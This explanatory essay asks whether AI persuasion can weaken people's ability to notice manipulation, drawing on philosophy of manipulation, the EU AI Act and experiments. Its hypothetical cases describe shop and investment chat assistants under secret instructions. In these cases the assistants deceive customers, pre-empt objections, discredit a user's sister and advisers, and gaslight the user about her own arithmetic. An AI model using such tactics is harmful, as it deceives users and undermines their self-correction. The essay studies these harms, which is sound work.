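# Can AI persuasion weaken people's ability to notice manipulation, and what would that mean for human agency?

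## What is manipulation, and what would it mean to notice it?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Today that mostly means chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. Persuasion in this broad sense can be fair or unfair, and manipulation is one unfair kind. Roughly, it is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement instead of giving them good reasons, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

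Some researchers argue that manipulation by AI systems gives people false beliefs and also weakens their ability to discover that those beliefs are false. If they are right, the second harm makes the first much harder to repair. But the claim that people are poor at noticing AI influence is different from the claim that exposure to it makes them worse at noticing it, and either could be true without the other.

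### A shop assistant with secret instructions

Suppose someone needs headphones for a long flight and asks the chat assistant on a shop's website for advice. The shop has instructed the assistant to promote one brand, call it Corvo, and the customer doesn't know this. (Salvi and colleagues have built a similar shopping experiment.) The kind of influence the assistant has on the customer depends on what it writes next.

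It might only list six models with their prices, weights and battery lives, which is informing. It might instead argue that the Corvo cancels noise better than anything else at the price and that this matters on a plane. Suppose both points are true. The customer can check them and still buy something cheaper, so this is persuading in the narrow, respectable sense used by Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*: offering people reasons they can inspect and reject.

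The assistant might instead deceive the customer by writing that the battery lasts forty hours when it lasts twenty. Or, if the customer has mentioned a fear of flying, it might bring up that fear in every reply until the fear determines what the customer buys. Most people would call that manipulation, even if every sentence were true. Finally, the assistant might coerce the customer by withholding a refund the shop owes them until they agree to take the Corvo. The customer understands what is happening and gives in because refusing would mean going without the refund.

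These categories are harder to separate than the examples suggest. Manipulation often uses deception, and even the plain list can steer people if the Corvo always comes first. The secret instruction is also behind all five versions, including the ones that look innocent.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Take the persuading version again. The argument for the Corvo is sound, and the instruction stays secret. Has the shop manipulated the customer?

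*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of digital tools to "covertly influence" another person's choices by finding and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. An influence is covert if people are not conscious of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. This account is attractive because it cleanly separates manipulation from argument and coercion. Someone who argues with you or robs you at gunpoint acts openly, while a manipulator needs you not to notice the influence.

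The phrase about what people could easily become aware of makes manipulation depend on the target's own ability to notice it. If a customer became less able to notice, more of what the shop does would count as manipulating that customer, even though the shop had changed nothing.

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have a standard to meet, and that to act manipulatively is to try to make someone's states "fall short of these ideals". He sets out the proposal in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026). A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice at hand. On this account, deception is a special case of a wider kind of trickery. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk,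 a critic of the view, calls it the most influential account of manipulation.

On Noggle's view, the sound argument for the Corvo does not seem manipulative, since the customer ends up believing true things about headphones. (One could object that the customer also falsely believes the assistant is neutral, in which case it matters how much that belief contributed to the choice.) The replies that keep returning to the fear of flying are manipulative because they intensify the fear and draw attention to it. Gaslighting is also manipulative. It makes people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's. The faulty belief it creates is about their own reliability, and they would need to trust their judgement to notice their other faulty beliefs.

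Philosophers disagree about whose standards decide whether a belief or feeling is faulty. On Noggle's 1996 account, I manipulate you if I try to give you what I consider a bad belief or a misplaced feeling. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard. The choice matters in practice for chatbots because nobody quite knows what it would mean for a language model to regard a belief as faulty, whereas anyone can check the claim about the battery by timing how long it lasts.

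People also say that manipulation "bypasses reason", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it is hard to read this phrase in a way that is neither too strict nor too loose. Taken literally, it fits the subliminal advertisement of popular legend, which makes you buy a drink without any thought, but hardly any everyday manipulation. The anxious customer, for example, does deliberate, but badly. If any non-rational influence counts, then graphic warnings on cigarette packets and dressing up for a job interview are both manipulation. Some recent versions drop the idea of a bypass. Massimo Renzo, for example, holds that manipulators make use of our capacity to act for reasons and turn it against us.

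In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, a test that looks at the influencer rather than the target. Influence is manipulative if and only if the influencer aims for someone to do, think or feel something through a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. The typical manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had shown the target no reasons at all.

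So the sound argument for the Corvo may be manipulative after all. If the instruction amounts to "sell the Corvo by whatever works", the shop would have used a bad argument just as readily, and the customer got a good one by luck. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully.

Klenk's account is broad enough to include parents who steer small children, which he accepts, and he treats coercion as a special case. This doesn't commit him to saying that such parents do wrong, because he denies that manipulation is wrong by definition. The breadth may be an advantage when the account is applied to AI. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, Klenk writes of non-accidental influence, a category that can include recommender systems and generative AI,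 whose intentions people could debate endlessly. If a company trains a chatbot on sales or users' approval, the training rewards whatever works, whether or not it works by giving users reasons. That is close to what Klenk means by indifference, even if nobody at the company planned to trick anyone.

### The guilt trip that everyone can see

The hardest case for the hidden-influence account comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, whom Klenk quotes. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous, and over a weekend he tells her again and again that she will make her parents sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty. It does, and she cancels the trip. Nothing is hidden from Janice, who can see what her father wants and how he is trying to get it, but most people would still say that he manipulated her.

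Klenk adds the digital case of Zaire, an expert in targeting who works in online marketing. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and does her best to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that Janice either could not resist the pressure, in which case her father coerced her, or could resist it but did not, in which case she acted on bad reasons. They say the decision was hers in both cases, because she knew about the influence while she was deciding and could weigh it like any other consideration. The influence would be manipulation, on their view, only if she could not see what was being done or was misled about how it worked.

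The coercion half of the reply is weak here because Janice had a perfectly acceptable alternative, which was to go to New York. The reply then depends on the claim that bad reasons moved her. Noggle could agree and say that this is just what manipulation is, so the dispute is partly about what "manipulation" means. A weaker claim is that only the manipulator's *intentions* must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone and whose intentions are obvious.

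Klenk also objects to what follows from defining manipulation as successfully hidden influence. On that definition, influence stops being manipulation once the target sees through it. Whether a salesman's ploy counts as manipulation would then depend on the customer's alertness, or on luck. Victims who could have noticed would seem partly at fault, and governments would be inclined to educate the public when they ought to regulate the manipulators. Klenk concedes that one could instead define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require the hiding to succeed.

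The dispute about the word also involves a factual question, which is whether people can resist manipulation once they notice it. The defenders assume that they can, because people can discount an attempt to influence them if they know about it. Janice and Zaire are invented, so their example can't establish how often this fails, but it shows that it could. There is some evidence that it does fail. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a study of warnings against manipulative chatbots, cites earlier research in which people recognised manipulation but did not change their behaviour.

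It is therefore safer to distinguish manipulation from covert influence. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement. *Covert influence* is influence whose existence, aim or method the target cannot see. Much manipulation is covert, but the guilt trip is not. The sound argument with the secret instruction is covert whether or not it is manipulative. Experimenters do not always make this distinction. Smith and colleagues, for instance, define AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. That is reasonable for their purpose, but by that definition a user who sees the steering and its objective is no longer being manipulated, whatever the user then does.

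Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen argue that the features that make an influence manipulative combine in different ways, and that none of them is always required. Barnhill advises identifying which feature of an influence is worrying and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem.

### How European law words it

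The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, bans certain manipulative systems. Article 5(1)(a), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The system must also thereby cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

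The drafters drew on several of the accounts above. The phrase "beyond a person's consciousness" reflects the idea that manipulation is hidden. But the text lists manipulative techniques as an alternative to subliminal ones, so on its plain wording an open technique can qualify, and a chatbot that guilt-tripped its users would not be exempt merely because they could see it doing so. The words "or the effect" mean that nobody has to prove an aim of distorting behaviour, although "purposefully" suggests that intent still matters.

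This clause is unlikely to apply to the headphone shop, because overpaying for a pair of headphones is not significant harm. The second harm that worries researchers, a lasting loss of the ability to notice manipulation, would seem to count only through the harmful decisions it led to, because the clause ties impaired ability to a decision the person then takes. The Act's preamble leaves a little more room to count the loss itself, because it mentions harms that may accumulate over time (*AI Act Documents*).

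The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Sources disagree about when authorities could begin to enforce it. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the enforcement rules, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025. *Red Lines* also reports that a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action under Article 5. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the article's wording on manipulation unchanged but added two prohibitions, on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

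The scope of that wording is still uncertain. The European Commission thinks it may cover companion and mental-support chatbots that exert manipulative or deceptive influence, along with the most harmful "dark patterns", interface designs that trick or pressure users. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and authorities must judge case by case, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

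### Four things to notice

To ask whether people "notice AI manipulation" is to ask at least four questions, and studies measure them separately.

| What the person notices | What a study can ask | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | Did a person or a program write this? | Who in fact wrote it |
| The speaker is pushing | Was your partner neutral, or trying to change your mind? | The instructions the researchers gave |
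| What it is pushing towards | Which product or opinion did it favour? | The same instructions |
| One's own view has moved | Did the conversation change what you think? | Ratings from before and after |

*Authorship detection* is telling whether an AI produced a message. *Steering detection* is telling that a conversation partner is pushing towards a particular belief or choice. It covers the second and third rows of the table, and a person can manage one of these and fail at the other. The customer in the headphone shop knows that the assistant is a chatbot but may not realise that it is pushing. Another customer may sense a push but wrongly guess that the shop wants to sell its most expensive model. A third may notice the campaign for the Corvo and still leave with a higher opinion of it, sincerely believing that they had always thought so.

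These gaps appear in real conversations. Before their main experiment, Smith and colleagues interviewed twelve volunteers who had just talked to a manipulative chatbot whose suspicious messages were labelled. One had felt that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how" until the labels gave the behaviour a name. That person had noticed the pushing but not the method, which is more specific than any of the four things in the table.

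A result about one kind of noticing does not show how well people do at the others. People who cannot tell AI-written essays from human ones may still recognize a sales pitch. From a label reading "You are chatting with an AI", people learn the answer only to the question in the table's first row.

The ability to notice manipulation includes recognizing when it is absent. Someone who suspects manipulation in every conversation will catch every manipulator without being able to tell manipulation from honesty. If a study includes only manipulative partners, researchers can't distinguish general suspicion from ability. They have to include honest partners too, and count both the manipulation people miss and the false alarms they raise.

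### A low ability and a lowered one

Suppose a study finds that people detect when a chatbot is steering them 55 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. This shows that their ability is low, but not whether it used to be higher. Perhaps people were always this bad at it, including with human salesmen, and chatbots only exploit an existing weakness. *Degradation* means a fall in the ability, and showing one requires comparing the same people before and after exposure, or similar people with and without it.

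People's scores on a test of noticing manipulation can fall even if their ability hasn't changed. Chatbots are improving fast, so people may do worse with the latest one simply because its manipulation is harder to spot. Researchers also partly control how hard the test is. The first chatbot that Smith and colleagues built was often so blatant that the interviewees saw its intent unaided, and the team made it subtler for the main study. To show that people's ability has declined, researchers need to give everyone in the comparison a test of the same difficulty.

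If heavy chatbot users turn out to be worse at noticing manipulation, chatbots may have weakened that ability, or people who were less watchful to begin with may have taken to chatbots more readily. Some people may also still have the skill but have stopped using it because they trust the assistant, in which case a reminder might be enough to get them to use it again.

Only degradation would amount to the second of the two harms, because only then has someone damaged people's ability to notice manipulation rather than exploited an ability that was already low. The two problems also need different remedies. If people have always been poor at noticing manipulation, labels, warnings and rules for sellers may help, and the time anyone spends with a chatbot matters little. If exposure itself wears the ability down, the amount of exposure becomes a problem, and warnings that rely on people's own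 judgement would become steadily less effective for those who need them most.

### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers assign people to treatments by chance. The groups therefore start out alike on average in gullibility, politics and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference. Random assignment avoids the problem with heavy users, who chose their own level of use.

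The *control group* in an experiment is the group that does not get the treatment, and what it gets instead determines what the experiment can show. Smith and colleagues gave 488 people a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. One group saw disclosures of the chatbot's tactics during the conversation and the control group did not, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of the disclosures. To measure the effect of the manipulation itself, researchers would need to compare these people with others who talked to an honest chatbot or to none. To test whether manipulation weakens the ability to notice it, they would give one group manipulative conversations and the control group harmless ones, then give both groups the same new detection task.

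Researchers usually measure influence by *belief shift*, the difference between a person's rating of a statement before and after a conversation. To compare shifts across studies that use different scales, such as 0 to 100 and 1 to 7, they use the *standard deviation*, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.

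Simon describes a British study in which more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with 19 different language models. Compared with a control group, their views moved by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If answers on that scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect would be 10 divided by 25, or 0.4 standard deviations. A shift of 0.6 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 would be equally large. An effect of 0.4 would move someone from the middle of the control group to a position above about 65% of its members. By a rough convention, psychologists call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

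A mean shift of 10 points might come from everyone moving a little, or from one person in five moving by 50 points while the rest stay put. For a question about manipulation, those are very different situations. A small experiment can also miss a real effect by chance, so when researchers report no difference, readers need to know how large a difference the experiment could have detected.

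## How could manipulation damage the ability to correct oneself?

People pick up false beliefs all the time and later drop many of them. Researchers who worry about a second harm think that manipulation can interfere with the dropping. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People correct their errors by checking beliefs against evidence, against other people's views and against what happens when they act.
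2. Manipulation can corrupt these checks as well as the belief.
3. A person cannot discover that a check is corrupt by relying on that same check.
4. So the error may last, and the person may be open to the next one.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, and the third is close to self-evident. If your bathroom scales read two kilos light, weighing yourself on them again won't reveal the error, but the scales at the gym could. The conclusion is therefore only that the error *may* last. Whether it does depends largely on how many of the available checks manipulation can affect.

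### Ines and the fund

Suppose Ines has $20,000 in savings and asks the chat assistant in an investment app what to do with it. The company behind the app also runs a high-fee fund and has secretly instructed the assistant to recommend it. Ines comes to believe that this fund will do better than her sister's low-fee index fund, which follows the whole stock market. After a year, Ines has made 3 per cent, or $600. Her sister's fund has grown by 9 per cent, which would have earned Ines $1,800.

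To correct herself, Ines has to notice that the result is surprising given what she believed, and suspect the assistant, not just bad luck. She also has to lower her trust in the assistant, on this subject and perhaps on others, and revise her belief about the fund.

People often correct an error without lowering their trust in its source. If Ines sells the fund but still trusts the assistant, she will probably take its next recommendation. She could also lower her trust without first seeing a bad result. If she learned who owned the fund, she would have what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, a reason to stop trusting the way she formed her belief, even if the belief happened to be true.

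Each of the four steps can fail, and philosophers had described most of the ways before anyone had a chatbot.

### An objection she was told to expect

Suppose that when Ines bought the fund, the assistant had also told her that people with index funds would soon say theirs were doing better, and that such people don't understand risk. Ines wouldn't be surprised when her sister mentioned the 9 per cent, and she would already have a reason to dismiss it.

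In *Evidential Preemption* (2021), the philosopher Endre Begby calls it evidential pre-emption when a speaker makes a claim and also warns the listener that evidence against it is coming. The warning is meant to suggest that the evidence is misleading, or that the speaker has already allowed for it. In one of Begby's examples, the American television host Bill O'Reilly told viewers in 2015 that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were automation and the cost of doing business.

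Evidence should change your mind only if it is more likely when you are wrong than when you are right. Before the warning, Ines would have expected to hear about her sister's good returns mainly if the index fund was better. After it, she expects to hear about them either way, so hearing about them gives her very little evidence that the fund is better. Nguyen points out in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that such a warning can even make the speaker more credible. The assistant made a prediction that came true, which gives Ines some reason to trust it more.

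Begby thinks it can be *rational* to respond like this. If I am justified in taking your word for something, I am also justified in trusting your assessment of the evidence for it, which includes your warning. This makes what Begby calls "epistemic grooming" possible. But the same technique can also be used for good, as when a doctor tells a patient which rumours about a vaccine to expect.

Butzer (2024) argues in *Against Evidential Preemption* that a warning that others will disagree has no rational force of its own. If you asked a stranger for the time and heard "Other people may tell you it's four o'clock, but it's two", you would trust this less than a plain "two", because the warning is itself evidence that people disagree, and a sensible listener takes that into account at once. A constitutional law professor's warning about what others will say of a court ruling may well work, but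 that is because you already trusted the professor over the people in your local pub and would have discounted their opinions without any warning.

Thomas Kelly, another critic, imagines two equal experts, each ready to pre-empt the other, with a coin toss deciding which you meet first. He thinks it would be absurd for your belief to depend on the toss. Butzer reports that Begby agrees about the coin toss and says pre-emption is most powerful when the listener has good reason to trust one speaker and knows nothing about the other.

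Butzer's argument seems stronger for ideal listeners. That matters less for the self-correction argument, because he accepts that the technique often works on real people, though his only evidence is how much speakers use it. Both philosophers also say its success depends on the listener already trusting the speaker. Ines has plenty of trust in an assistant that has been right about her tax return and her mortgage. The assistant has another advantage over O'Reilly, who had to give his warning in advance because he wouldn't be there when the objection came up. Ines can paste her sister's message into the app and get an answer in seconds.

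### A source that gives no grounds for suspicion

Suppose Ines is surprised anyway. She now has to work out what went wrong, and the assistant is only one of the candidates.

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed in 2010 that people check what others tell them as they take it in. They called this *epistemic vigilance*. Listeners notice whether a speaker seems competent and well-meaning and has been reliable before, and whether the message fits what they already know. According to Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, listeners are checking for reasons to doubt, and they accept the message by default if they find none.

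Maynard suggests that chatbots based on language models may not trigger people's vigilance. Someone who talks fluently about bond yields has usually studied them, and someone who spends an hour on your savings has given up an hour. A language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong, and it gives up almost nothing by being patient. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". They are real, but they don't indicate what they would in a person. People learned to discount advertisers' claims, partly because advertisers obviously want something. The assistant has no visible motive, although the company that deploys it may have one.

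The evidence is strongest for fluency. In experiments that Maynard cites, people judged fluent statements to be truer even when they knew enough to recognize them as false, and explicit warnings did not remove the effect. He adds that the assistant seems both warm and competent, as a trustworthy expert would, and that companies train their models on human approval, which teaches the models to agree with people. He is also concerned about what people delegate. If Ines asks the assistant whether her sister's comparison is fair, she is leaving the assistant to evaluate its own advice.

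Maynard says that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. He also limits it to systems that companies design to be useful, and excludes deliberate manipulation. Applying it to Ines's assistant is therefore an inference, but a modest one, because a sales assistant built on a language model has the same fluency and patience.

More importantly, most of what Maynard describes is people failing to become vigilant in the first place. Their ability to be vigilant is poorly suited to chatbots, but it hasn't declined. Only delegating judgement might weaken that ability, because people would practise it less. People also learn much of their vigilance, as they did with advertising over the twentieth century, so they might get better at noticing manipulation by chatbots too.

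### Nobody left to ask

If Ines does begin to suspect the assistant, she would naturally ask someone else, and then it matters whom she is willing to believe.

Nguyen distinguishes two situations that people tend to confuse. In an *epistemic bubble*, you don't hear certain voices because your sources leave them out, possibly by accident. In an *echo chamber*, you may hear those voices, but other members have taught you not to trust them. A bubble bursts when someone shows you what you have been missing, but showing the same thing to a member of an echo chamber may only strengthen their beliefs, especially if the leaders have predicted that outsiders would say it.

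In an echo chamber, trust in insiders and distrust of outsiders reinforce each other. Members who trust the insiders believe what they say about outsiders, and the resulting distrust keeps members from hearing anything that could lower their trust in the insiders. Nguyen draws on a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose constant attacks on the mainstream media gave his listeners a reason to discount nearly everyone who disagreed with him.

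Intelligent, diligent people can belong to an echo chamber. Nguyen imagines a teenager raised in one who eagerly seeks out new sources, investigates their credentials and rejects the ones that fail. These are good intellectual habits, but the teenager judges each new source by beliefs that came from the echo chamber, so every investigation confirms them. The teenager also can't detect the problem by noticing how many people they distrust, because widespread distrust is sometimes justified. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to think that most people around them were corrupt and wanted to undermine their true beliefs.

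Nguyen is writing about communities, but the assistant can create the same pattern of trust in one person, Ines. It has already written that her sister doesn't understand risk. It might add that financial journalists live off advertising from index funds and that the adviser at her bank works on commission. The claim about the adviser could even be true. Ines then has a reason to discount what she hears from anyone who might lower her trust in the assistant.

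It is hard to say how many people live in real echo chambers. Several studies have found that partisans read plenty of news from the other side, and some researchers conclude that the worry is exaggerated. Nguyen replies that those findings are evidence only against bubbles, because members of an echo chamber can read the other side's news and disbelieve it. That is correct, but it also means that records of what people read can't show that echo chambers are common. To show that, researchers would have to measure whom people trust and why.

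### Doubting her own arithmetic

Even if Ines gets past all of this, she might still not revise her belief, because she doesn't trust herself. She adds up the fund's fees and finds that they have taken most of her gains. The assistant replies that she has misread the fee table, as she did last time, and that she tends to panic about money, which she told it in the spring. She doubts her calculation and closes the spreadsheet.

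This kind of manipulation is called gaslighting, after the 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she can't trust her perception of the gas lights in their home (Kirk-Giannini, *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*). Spear (2019), in *Gaslighting, Confabulation, and Epistemic Innocence*, describes it as an attack on "epistemic self-trust" and models it on a disagreement between equals. When someone as capable as you disagrees with you, you have some reason to think again, and a gaslighter exploits that.

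Of the four kinds of interference, gaslighting fits the argument best. Pre-emption weakens particular objections, and an echo chamber discredits particular people, but gaslighting undermines Ines's confidence in her own judgement. She needs that judgement to weigh the evidence, choose whom to believe, and read her bank statement or the scales at the gym, so if she loses confidence in it, all her other checks get weaker at once.

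Gaslighting also helps explain why one error might leave a person open to the next. Ines no longer trusts her own arithmetic, so she is likely to go back to the assistant. Rietdijk, in *Post-truth politics and collective gaslighting*, argues that politicians can do something similar to a whole public when they introduce counternarratives, discredit their critics and deny fairly plain facts. This leaves people disoriented and unable to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Someone in that state may not be attached to any particular falsehood, but has little protection against new ones. Rietdijk relies on examples from contemporary politics, which show how this could happen but not how often it does.

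### Do the harms feed one another?

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, make a similar argument about whole societies. They describe three ways AI could damage people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs. AI systems can persuade and manipulate people, they encourage *cognitive offloading* (letting a tool do thinking one would otherwise do oneself), and they create feedback loops in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output and the range of ideas shrinks. Yang and colleagues think these mechanisms probably amplify one another. They also point out that societies need good collective judgement to deal with any risk, including this one, and urge people to act before that judgement erodes.

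Epistemic risks may tend to perpetuate themselves. People who are used to letting an assistant think for them may be easier to manipulate, and people whom it has manipulated into trusting it may let it do more of their thinking. Eventually they may be unable to notice that anything needs fixing.

The evidence for this is uneven. Yang and colleagues collect findings on each mechanism separately, but they infer the amplification themselves and call it likely, not proven. On offloading, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which people who had used AI help gave up sooner and did worse when they had to work alone. This is causal evidence about working without the assistant, not about noticing when it is misleading. Later that year, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still described AI's role in *sustained*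 offloading as unproven. One often-cited survey found that people who use AI tools more do worse on critical thinking, but they chose how much to use them, so the tools may not be the cause. Neither of the two 2026 papers establishes whether manipulation lowers people's ability to notice manipulation.

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, is wary of this kind of extrapolation. McKenna finds it easy to imagine that widespread use of persuasive AI might end in people losing the ability to construct and assess arguments, but hard to spell out step by step how that would happen. The work on offloading suggests that people might stop examining things for themselves because they find it easier to let a machine produce a summary. But finding that easier is very different from being unable to do anything else.

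Yang and colleagues don't think decline is inevitable. They say AI could also do more than any earlier tool to improve how people reason, though not by default. An assistant from a different company might have told Ines about the fees in its first reply.

### Most lies come out

One objection to the idea that manipulation damages self-correction is that people often find out they have been lied to. The psychologist Hugo Mercier has gathered evidence that most propaganda and advertising campaigns in history changed few minds. McKenna uses this work to argue that there may be limits to how persuadable people are, however good the technology gets. If manipulation easily disabled people's ability to check what they are told, centuries of professional persuasion should have changed more minds.

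That should lower estimates of how often the whole sequence happens. But the record omits lies that were never discovered. It also comes mostly from messages sent to large audiences, so it may be a weaker guide to cases like Ines's, who has spent a year talking with an AI that remembers what frightens her.

A related objection is that false beliefs have consequences, which can show people their mistake. The headphone customer who was promised forty hours of battery will know by the end of the second flight that the promise was false. Feedback this quick and clear can protect people very well. Maynard expects people to become properly sceptical of chatbots if they repeatedly run into errors and can see that the chatbot caused them, though he adds that many errors may go unnoticed.

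Ines is worse off than the customer with the headphones, because a gap of six percentage points in one year could be luck, and she might need many years to be confident that it wasn't. Someone with a false belief about a distant war may never suffer for it.

Even a clear result can correct only people who will accept it. In 2016 Edgar Welch, a follower of the Pizzagate conspiracy theory, took a rifle to a Washington pizza restaurant to rescue the children he believed were captive there. Finding none corrected his belief, and he surrendered to the police. But Nguyen relates that members of the forum where Welch had learned the theory decided he was a paid actor and took the episode as further proof of the conspiracy.

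### Other people can see what Ines cannot

The strongest objection is that people correct one another. Ines may be unable to see that the assistant has misled her, but her sister can see it and tell her, so the mistake need not last.

Nguyen gives the example of Derek Black, who grew up with a neo-Nazi father and was a star of white nationalist radio while still a teenager. When Black went to college, almost everyone shunned him, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, began inviting him to Shabbat dinners. Black gradually came to trust Stevenson, then saw how badly his upbringing had misled him, and spent years rebuilding his picture of the world. Arguments from strangers could not have done this, because Black had learned to discount strangers. Nguyen concludes that the way out of an echo chamber is through a trusted outsider. Black had that chance only because someone patient happened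 to offer it, and Nguyen admits that nobody knows how to produce such trust reliably.

Defenders of the argument have three replies, and the simplest is that conversations with chatbots are private. When O'Reilly told his viewers why wages had fallen, economists and rival broadcasters could hear him and answer. Only Ines has seen what the assistant wrote to her, so her sister can't rebut its remark about her grasp of risk unless Ines tells her about it.

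Another reply is that the people who might correct Ines may be consulting the same system. Suppose her sister asks the same assistant and it recommends the same fund. If Ines treats her sister's advice as independent confirmation, she makes a mistake that Nguyen illustrates with an image from Wittgenstein, in which a reader grows more confident in a headline with each extra copy of the same newspaper. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of "monocultures", in which everyone's AI systems favour the same ways of gathering information, framing problems and weighing evidence.

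These two replies are in tension. If assistants tell each person something different, Ines and her sister will at least discover that they disagree, which often prompts people to check. If everyone hears the same thing, the sisters won't disagree, but the claim is hardly private, and anyone who doesn't use the system can examine it. Manipulation would be hardest to correct if assistants gave everyone the same slant but worded it differently for each person. That is possible, but defenders can't assume it.

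McKenna's reply, the last one, concerns which arguments reach people at all. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of all of them alone. People depend on what McKenna calls a marketplace of arguments, supplied by friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks. A person needs time to produce an argument and get others to read it, while a company with a capable language model can produce thousands in minutes. Very few companies can afford to build such a model, so those few could decide which arguments most people ever encounter.

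This doesn't require bad intentions, bad arguments, or unusually persuasive chatbots, and McKenna doubts that chatbots are unusually persuasive. Ines and her sister might read only sound arguments about funds and check each one carefully, but still not find out which arguments were missing. McKenna's point is a stronger reply to the social-correction objection than the other two, because it applies to people who talk to each other openly and reason well. But he is describing a power that a few companies could have, and rivals might use it to contradict one another.

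All these objections are compatible with the third premise, that Ines can't find a faulty check by relying on it. They point to a different check she could use, such as her bank balance or her sister. The second premise, that manipulation can corrupt the checks, therefore matters most, and it has to mean more than corrupting one check, which is easy and happens every day. For the error to last, manipulation has to reach nearly all the checks that would have exposed it, and keep reaching them. The assistant does this to Ines because she gets her financial news from it, asks it what to make of her sister and lets it explain her returns. Someone who asks the same assistant for recipes, and asks her sister about money, is in much less danger.

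## Can someone who reasons perfectly and knows of the bias still be misled?

Ines mistook fluent writing for expertise and let the assistant talk her out of her own arithmetic. If such mistakes were the whole problem, better habits would fix it. We can test whether they are by replacing Ines with an ideal reasoner who forgets nothing, never panics and gives every piece of evidence the weight it deserves.

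A chatbot can still often mislead this reasoner if she is wrong about how it chooses what to tell her. If she is right about that, it can only rarely make her very sure of a falsehood.

### Multiplying the odds

The ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that is easiest to use with odds. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of a claim gives it odds of 4 to 1, or simply 4. When new evidence arrives, she multiplies:

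odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose Ines is undecided about whether the high-fee fund is better than the index fund, so her odds are 1. She then reads a news story that favours the high-fee fund. Such stories make up 60 per cent of the news if the fund is better and 40 per cent if it is worse. The story therefore multiplies her odds by 60/40, or 1.5, making her 60 per cent sure that the high-fee fund is better. A second favourable story raises her odds to 2.25, or 69 per cent. An unfavourable story would divide her odds by 1.5, cancelling out one favourable story.

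But if somebody picks the stories for her, the formula should use the probability of her being *shown* a favourable story, which may be quite different from the probability of one being written. An ideal reasoner who overlooks this will calculate correctly from the wrong probabilities.

### A judge who knows the prosecutor's method

Economists had already studied what happens when the reasoner takes the bias into account. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) opens with the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the full result honestly. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

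Without any investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant is more likely innocent than guilty. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the test flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, so the judge knows that half of those flagged are guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely, though a very slightly stricter test would make guilt the more likely of the two anyway. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty.

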